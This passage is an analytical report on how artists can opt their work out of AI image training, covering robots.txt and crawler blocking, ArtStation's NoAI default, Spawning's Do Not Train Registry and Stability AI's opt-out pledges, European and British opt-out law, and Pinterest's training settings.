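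With network blocking, by contrast, the site refuses to send the file. The site's server, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, identifies crawlers by their name, internet address or behavior and blocks them. A crawler that passes for an ordinary visitor can still download the file.

### What artists could use, and which crawlers complied

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo et al., 2025) surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt, though over 97% wanted some way to block AI crawlers. Of those who learned about robots.txt from the survey, 75% said they would probably use it, but 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. One artist asked why a polite notice on a website would stop companies that copyright hadn't stopped.

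The survey probably dates from 2024, since Liu and colleagues first posted the paper that November. The 59% is more striking because the respondents were probably more worried and better informed than artists in general. The researchers recruited them through artists' professional networks, and most of those who had taken steps against AI were already using Glaze.

Many of them could not have used robots.txt even if they had known about it. The study also examined 1,182 personal websites belonging to members of two American artists' associations, and most used hosting services that did not let the artists edit the file.

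| Host | Share of artists' sites | Artists' control over robots.txt | Sites disallowing AI crawlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squarespace | 20.7% | A switch for AI crawlers | 17% |
| ArtStation | 20.4% | None | 0% |
| Wix (paid) | 9.3% | Full | 0% |
| Adobe Portfolio | 4.8% | A switch for search engines | 0% |
| Carbonmade | 1.5% | None | 100% |

Carbonmade disallowed AI crawlers for all its customers. Squarespace let customers block them with a single button, but five out of six artists didn't use it. This is good evidence for the protesters' argument about defaults, because nearly all the artists surveyed wanted protection but few of those who could turn it on had done so. ArtStation's robots.txt did not disallow AI crawlers, though the site made automated visitors pass a captcha-like test.

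To find out which crawlers complied, the team set up two websites whose robots.txt files disallowed AI crawlers, and recorded visits from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted. Seven complied, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file and ignored it. The ninth, which fetches pages for ChatGPT users, visited once without reading the file, although it complied when the researchers tested it directly. Of 23 crawlers that smaller companies use to fetch pages for add-on apps in ChatGPT, only one read and obeyed the file.

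The large companies therefore behaved better than artists expected. But the test could identify only crawlers that gave their real names or came from known addresses. It also concerned robots.txt, so it does not show whether anyone obeys "noai". Few sites use that tag, so a developer could easily overlook it. Liu and colleagues found it on 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2024, and IPTC's *noai / noimageai meta robots*, a more recent count of publishers, found it or a similar tag on one of 502. People can also save pictures by hand for fine-tuning, without using a crawler.

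Blocking crawlers also had problems. Cloudflare offered a one-click option that stopped 17 AI crawlers, but it did not publish the list. Only 5.7% of the popular Cloudflare sites that the team could check had turned the option on. Blocking also could not separate search from training when a company used one crawler for both. Blocking Googlebot would have kept pictures away from Google's AI models, but it would also have removed the artist from Google's search results. A special entry in robots.txt could avoid this, but most artists could not edit that file.

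Some of these figures are now out of date. 404 Media reported that Cloudflare announced in 2025 that it would start blocking AI crawlers by default unless a site's owner gave permission, and that Patreon had recently begun using Cloudflare's technology to block them. In July 2026, Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) introduced separate controls for search, training and agents (programs that act for a user). From September 15, Cloudflare would block training and agent crawlers by default for new customers, but only on pages with ads. According to *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*, a crawler with several purposes would fall under the strictest setting that applied to it. A site that blocks training would therefore block Googlebot too, so artists who depend on search have much the same choice as before.

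### A new owner changes the default

On August 10, 2026, Epic announced that it was selling ArtStation to KitBash, a company that supplies ready-made 3D models and scenery. Many artists hoped for a new AI policy, and many who had left would return only if there were one, according to Creative Bloq's *What does the sale of ArtStation and Sketchfab mean for digital artists?* (2026). ArtStation replied that it had "trust to earn". It had claimed more than 3 million users at the time of the protest and now had over 10 million registered, though some of those accounts may belong to people who stopped posting years ago.

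On September 2, ArtStation turned on NoAI for every new and existing project. Artists who want to allow training can turn it off. "Artists should not have to opt in to ask us to safeguard their work," the company announced, as quoted in 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work*. Protesters had told the company nearly the same thing in 2022.

ArtStation also began working with Cloudflare to block known AI crawlers, though it admitted that no system can completely prevent scraping of public pictures. Blocking is probably more useful to most artists than the tag because, if it covers the servers that hold the image files, it can stop crawlers that don't read the tag. ArtStation promised that search engines could still index portfolios, so it presumably makes an exception for crawlers such as Googlebot.

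ArtStation did not ban generated images. It conceded that the "CreatedWithAI" label and filters had failed to stop these images from burying other work, and said it was developing better tools, but gave no date. One artist asked on X why the site would not simply ban them: "Is it for numbers? Subscriptions?" The company replied that it was still working out how to handle "complex workflows", which Creative Bloq considered no answer. A ban would be difficult to apply to artists who use AI for one step of a painting, but that does not explain why the site accepts pictures that came straight from a prompt.

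*ArtStation Has New Owners* (Plunkett, 2026) reports that artists' reactions mostly fell between "finally" and "fine, but it's too late". Plunkett thought these reactions were fair, since AI companies had had years to scrape the site. Some artists had already moved to Cara, a newer portfolio site. Cara had grown from 100,000 to 700,000 users in five days when artists were leaving Instagram over Meta's AI policies.

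## Have I Been Trained and Stability AI's promise to honor opt-outs

In September 2022 Carolyn Henderson, the wife and manager of the painter Steve Henderson, told MIT Technology Review that she had emailed Stability AI asking it to remove his work, but the company had "neither acknowledged nor answered" her. Tom Mason, Stability AI's chief technology officer, advised objecting artists to contact LAION, which had compiled the list of training images.

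That month the musician Holly Herndon and her husband, the artist Mat Dryhurst, launched a website called Have I Been Trained. They and Jordan Meyer had founded Spawning, a company that builds tools for artists to control how developers use their work. Spawning soon became a go-between for artists and Stability AI.

### Search, mark and check

Have I Been Trained let artists search LAION-5B for their pictures without downloading the dataset, but finding a picture did not get it removed. The German photographer Robert Kneschke found many of his stock photos in the dataset and asked LAION to take them out. LAION could have deleted its links to the photos, but according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Dataset Demands Money from Photographer Who Requested Removal* (2023), its lawyers replied that it kept only links, so "there are simply no pictures that could be deleted," and demanded money from him.

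By December 2022, users could also mark pictures they wanted developers to leave out of AI training. In Ars Technica's *Stability AI plans to let artists opt out of Stable Diffusion 3* (2022), reporters tried this with a flyer for the Atari game Pong. They uploaded the flyer, right-clicked several of the matches the site found and chose "Opt-Out This Image". The marked pictures then appeared in a list on their account.

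Spawning collects these marks in its Do Not Train Registry. It later added quicker ways to register, including a browser extension and an opt-out for a whole web domain. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains that its Data Diligence software runs while a developer downloads the pictures on a list such as LAION-5B. The software compares the pictures' addresses with the registry in large batches and also looks for other machine-readable opt-outs.

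A developer may download the pictures months or years after a crawler read the site's robots.txt, and usually won't look at the file again. Someone who registers a picture in the meantime can still keep it out of the next model if the developer checks the registry.

### Copies, owners and old models

Each registry entry covers one web address. Suppose Erin Hanson had registered the small copy of "Aspen Flame" in LAION-5B. A developer using Spawning's software would skip that file but could still download a larger copy that a fan had posted on Pinterest. Spawning concedes that there is no effective way to register a picture everywhere it appears. The picture at an address can also change. The opt-out then covers the new picture, and the old one may be unprotected at another address.

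The Ars Technica reporters did not own the Pong flyer, and nobody asked them to prove ownership. Spawning later said it had reviewed each copyright claim by hand, according to The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*. This is believable for the roughly 40,000 images that people marked on the site, which would take about 670 hours to review at a minute each. Spawning could not have reviewed tens of millions of pictures from large companies the same way, and presumably relied on the companies' word. It made sense for Spawning to have people verify artists who wanted to opt in, because a false opt-in could hand over someone else's work, while a false opt-out does little harm beyond depriving the developer of a picture whose owner might not have minded.

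Opting out could not change Stable Diffusion 1 or 2, which Stability AI had already released, and it had no effect on developers who ignored the registry. In October 2023 Spawning launched Kudurru, a network that detected programs scraping images and could block them or send them the wrong pictures. In HOLO's *Mat Dryhurst Resurfaces Prescient Data Defence Network* (2025), Dryhurst recalls that Kudurru "shut down global AI image training" for two half-hour periods, but the accompanying picture shows only that it stopped one download program, img2dataset.

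### Eighty million works

On December 14, 2022, the day ArtStation published its unpopular FAQ on AI art, Stability AI announced that artists could remove their work from the training data for Stable Diffusion 3. "We are listening to artists and the community," a spokesperson told MIT Technology Review (*Artists can now opt out of the next version of Stable Diffusion*, 2022). Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, was less conciliatory in a tweet quoted by VentureBeat, writing "There is no legal reason for this we believe" and adding that the company was curious how different training data would change a model's output.

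Dryhurst initially expected artists to have a couple of weeks to opt out, but the deadline was March 3, 2023. Spawning then announced 78 million opted-out works, according to HOLO's *78 Million Artworks Removed from AI Training, Artist-Activist Group Says*, a figure soon rounded to 80 million. That is about 1.4% of LAION-5B and at most 3.5% of the 2.3 billion English-captioned pairs from which Stability AI drew the original training images, since some of the opted-out pictures may have had captions in other languages.

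People had individually marked only a little over 40,000 of the 80 million opted-out works, about one in 2,000. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that the rest came through platforms such as ArtStation and large rightsholders such as Shutterstock. ArtStation probably supplied only a small part. It hosted 0.05% of the images in Andy Baio's sample of the training data, and the same share of LAION-5B would be about 3 million. Most of the others may well have been stock images. The total therefore mainly reflects decisions by a few companies and is a poor measure of how many artists objected or even knew they could.

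Headlines that called these works "removed" were also premature, because Stability AI had not yet released the model that was supposed to exclude them.

In July 2023 Ben Brooks, Stability AI's head of public policy, gave a US Senate subcommittee a higher figure, promising to honor more than 160 million opt-out requests in training new Stable Diffusion models (Brooks, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*). He did not break the number down. When Senator Mazie Hirono pressed him on payment, he acknowledged that "there is no arrangement in place" for the billions of images in the initial training (PetaPixel, 2023, *Stability AI Boss Admits to Using ‘Billions’ of Images Without Consent*).

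Brooks also assured the senators that the training datasets had respected robots.txt. This is weak evidence of consent, since most artists surveyed by Liu and colleagues had never heard of the file, and site owners who used it before 2022 were mostly thinking about search engines.

### Did Stable Diffusion 3 leave them out?

Spawning announced in 2024 that Stability AI had kept its promise to honor opt-outs. Spawning's *In the EU, Opt-outs Are the Way Forward* reported that Stability AI had removed registered images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 3 and another image model, Stable Cascade, and called this "a huge win for rights holders".

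This is probably true. Spawning had supplied the list and worked with Stability AI on using it, and leaving out a few percent of the images would have been a small sacrifice for Stability AI. But Spawning also had a reason to advertise its product's success. It did not state in its announcement how many images were removed or whether the list included works registered after the March 2023 deadline.

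Stability AI's statements from 2023 are mostly promises. *Response to questions from Senator Tillis for Mr. Ben Brooks* (Brooks, 2023), written that August, describes filtering out opted-out works in the present tense, but then adds that the company "will incorporate these opt-out requests in future training." This leaves it unclear whether the company had yet filtered the data for any model. Spawning's announcement does not mention SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023, so there is less reason to think that SDXL's training data excluded registered works.

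Outsiders would struggle to check whether Stability AI honored the opt-outs. In *Stable Diffusion*, the European Open Source AI Index, which rates how openly developers document their models, found no training code for Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in October 2024, and considered the description of its training data unclear. Testing artists' names in prompts would not settle the question either. Su and colleagues found that names had little effect in version 3.5, but this was true of artists generally. A developer can also get that result by changing the captions while keeping the pictures.

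Stability AI later planned something closer to what artists had asked for. According to Music AI's *Stability AI Pitches Artist Payouts as Lawsuits Mount*, the company's new chief executive, Prem Akkaraju, proposed a marketplace where artists could choose to supply work for training and be paid for it. The marketplace was still only a plan, and the company was facing several copyright suits at the time.

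Spawning's registry has become less dependable. A 2026 catalog entry, *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, lists the public site as under maintenance and last updated in September 2025. Developers may still be able to check old entries, but artists may not be able to add new ones.

### Who should have to act?

Stability AI regards training as lawful with or without an opt-out, which would make honoring opt-outs voluntary. Brooks told the senators that its models learn ideas, facts and structures that copyright does not protect, "much like a student visiting a library or an art gallery". He argued that American law allows this as fair use and doubted that the technology would be possible without it.

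Karla Ortiz, a San Francisco illustrator who had found her own work in the training data, told MIT Technology Review that under an opt-out, "every single artist in the world is automatically opted in". She wanted Stability AI to destroy its database and every model trained on artists' work, although users would still have the copies of the models they had already downloaded. She suggested training on public-domain images and forming partnerships with museums and artists. Testifying at the same Senate hearing, Ortiz (2023) asked Congress for laws requiring artists' explicit permission.

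The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focused on the work that opting out requires. In AI as Normal Technology's *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It's not enough*, they imagined artists opting out 100 million images at one minute per image. With artists' time valued at $15 an hour, this would cost them $25 million, about a quarter of all the money Stability AI had raised by then. Artists would not be paid for this work, although the developer would benefit from the training.

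The same method puts the cost of marking the actual 40,000 images at only about $10,000. This is a small fraction of the hypothetical total because artists left nearly all of their images unmarked. Some may not have minded the training, but many did not know about it, and those who did had to find and mark every copy separately on the site. Opting out a whole domain is much quicker, but it helps only with sites the artist controls.

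Dryhurst acknowledged that the system was incomplete, telling VentureBeat that "technically anyone could scrape the web". But he expected most people to use a few models from large organizations, and he saw no reason for those organizations to refuse to honor opt-outs. Artists could register their wishes once with Spawning instead of contacting each developer. He hoped the registry would serve as a stopgap until there were laws or industry standards.

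That was a reasonable case in 2022, when Henderson's alternative was to send an email and get no reply. A voluntary registry can also make it easier for a company to avoid asking permission. When Senator Thom Tillis asked what Stability AI did to keep copyrighted material out of its training data, Brooks cited the 160 million opt-outs. Nearly all the pictures whose makers had not objected, including copyrighted ones, stayed available for training.

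### Could developers ask first?

The practical objection to opt-in is that nobody could find all the people to ask. Open Future's *AI and Creative Labor* quotes David Holz, the founder of Midjourney, as saying there was no real way to "get a hundred million images and know where they're coming from". LAION-5B, for example, has no column for an image's owner, its license or the page where its link appeared. A rich company might be able to license pictures from stock agencies instead, but a nonprofit that gives its dataset away would find that much harder to afford.

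The dataset builders caused some of this difficulty. LAION could have recorded which archived web page each link came from. That would have given developers a place to start looking for owners, though it would not have identified all of them.

In 2024 Spawning released PD12M, a set of 12.4 million images that are in the public domain or whose owners have given up copyright using CC0. The images come from Wikimedia Commons, museums and other cultural institutions, and iNaturalist, a site where people post pictures of plants and animals. The paper announcing PD12M describes it as large enough to train a foundation model, a general model that others can adapt. Spawning planned to use it to train a public-domain image model that artists could fine-tune on their own work.

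PD12M is good evidence against the claim that an open image dataset needs unlicensed work. But it is about 185 times smaller than the English part of LAION-5B, and its sources probably cover old paintings and wildlife much better than present-day illustration. Software wrote the captions, and if that software was trained on scraped pictures, a model trained on PD12M would still depend on those pictures indirectly.

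It is also a weak test of opt-in, because Spawning chose pictures that needed no permission and didn't have to find millions of living artists. A developer could combine such a set with work from artists who agree to take part. The combined set would have far less contemporary art than LAION-5B, and developers would have to decide whether more was worth paying for. This seems fairer than making artists search for their own pictures, even if the models are worse at first.

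### When an opt-out has legal force

European law gives companies a legal reason to honor opt-outs in some cases, though Mostaque saw none. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works in digital form. Article 3 lets research organizations and cultural institutions mine works for research if they have lawful access, and artists cannot opt out of this. Article 4 lets everyone else, including companies, mine works they can lawfully access unless the rightsholder has opted out "in an appropriate manner", for example by machine-readable means.

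Brooks acknowledged the European rule in his written answers. It is unclear whether the rule applies when a company trains a model in the United States and sells access in Germany, and other questions about its scope remain. Spawning says its registry meets the requirements in every member state, but it has an interest in that being true, and countries have adopted different rules for what counts as a proper opt-out.

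In December 2024 the British government proposed a similar system, which would let AI developers train on work unless its owners had reserved their rights. One mechanism it considered was a "do not train" registry. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the government has since shelved the plan. Respondents had complained that individuals and small businesses could not realistically opt out across many platforms and copies, much as Narayanan and Kapoor had argued.

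Europe has no single standard form of objection, so an artist may have to express the same wish several ways. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, counts at least ten independent technical signals in IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. Its guidance from March 2026 recommends thirteen techniques. Its survey of about 500 publishers shows how unevenly they use them:

| Signal | Share of publishers |
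|---|---|
| robots.txt disallows Common Crawl | 41.3% |
| robots.txt disallows OpenAI's training crawler | 38.1% |
| robots.txt disallows img2dataset | 12.6% |
| ai.txt, a consent file proposed by Spawning | 0.8% |

About half the publishers disallowed none of the AI crawlers that IPTC tracks. Of those that disallowed OpenAI's crawler, only 4% had a tdmrep.json file, which is meant for the European rule. Publishers often have lawyers and technical staff, so individual artists are unlikely to do better. The low figure for img2dataset is a particular problem for illustrators because that program downloads the pictures themselves.

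### Whose setting applies to a copy?

Pinterest, the largest source of images in Baio's sample, now trains its own image generators. Harrison Dupré's *Pinterest Changes User Terms So It Can Train AI on User Data* described an earlier policy that already allowed training on users' pictures regardless of when they posted them. Rijo's (2026) *Pinterest users who abuse AI tools can lose accounts from November 12* reports that a revised privacy policy specifically adds generative models, again for Pins of any age.

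Users can turn off a setting that lets Pinterest train its Canvas image generator on their data. The setting is on by default and reportedly applies to whichever account holds a copy of an image. Girdwood (2026), in *Pinterest's doubling down on Generative AI threatens to alienate tabletop artists*, gives the example of an illustrator who posts a character portrait and opts out. If another user saves the portrait to a public board and has left the setting on, Pinterest can train on that copy. Deleting the original does not remove the copies.

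Girdwood writes for a small hobby site, and his account of re-pinned images would be stronger if Pinterest confirmed it. If he is right, artists have even less control there than with Spawning's registry, where they could at least opt out a copy that someone else had posted. Pinterest's visual search already finds similar pictures, so the company could probably apply an artist's opt-out to copies too, but it would still need a way to tell which user was the artist.
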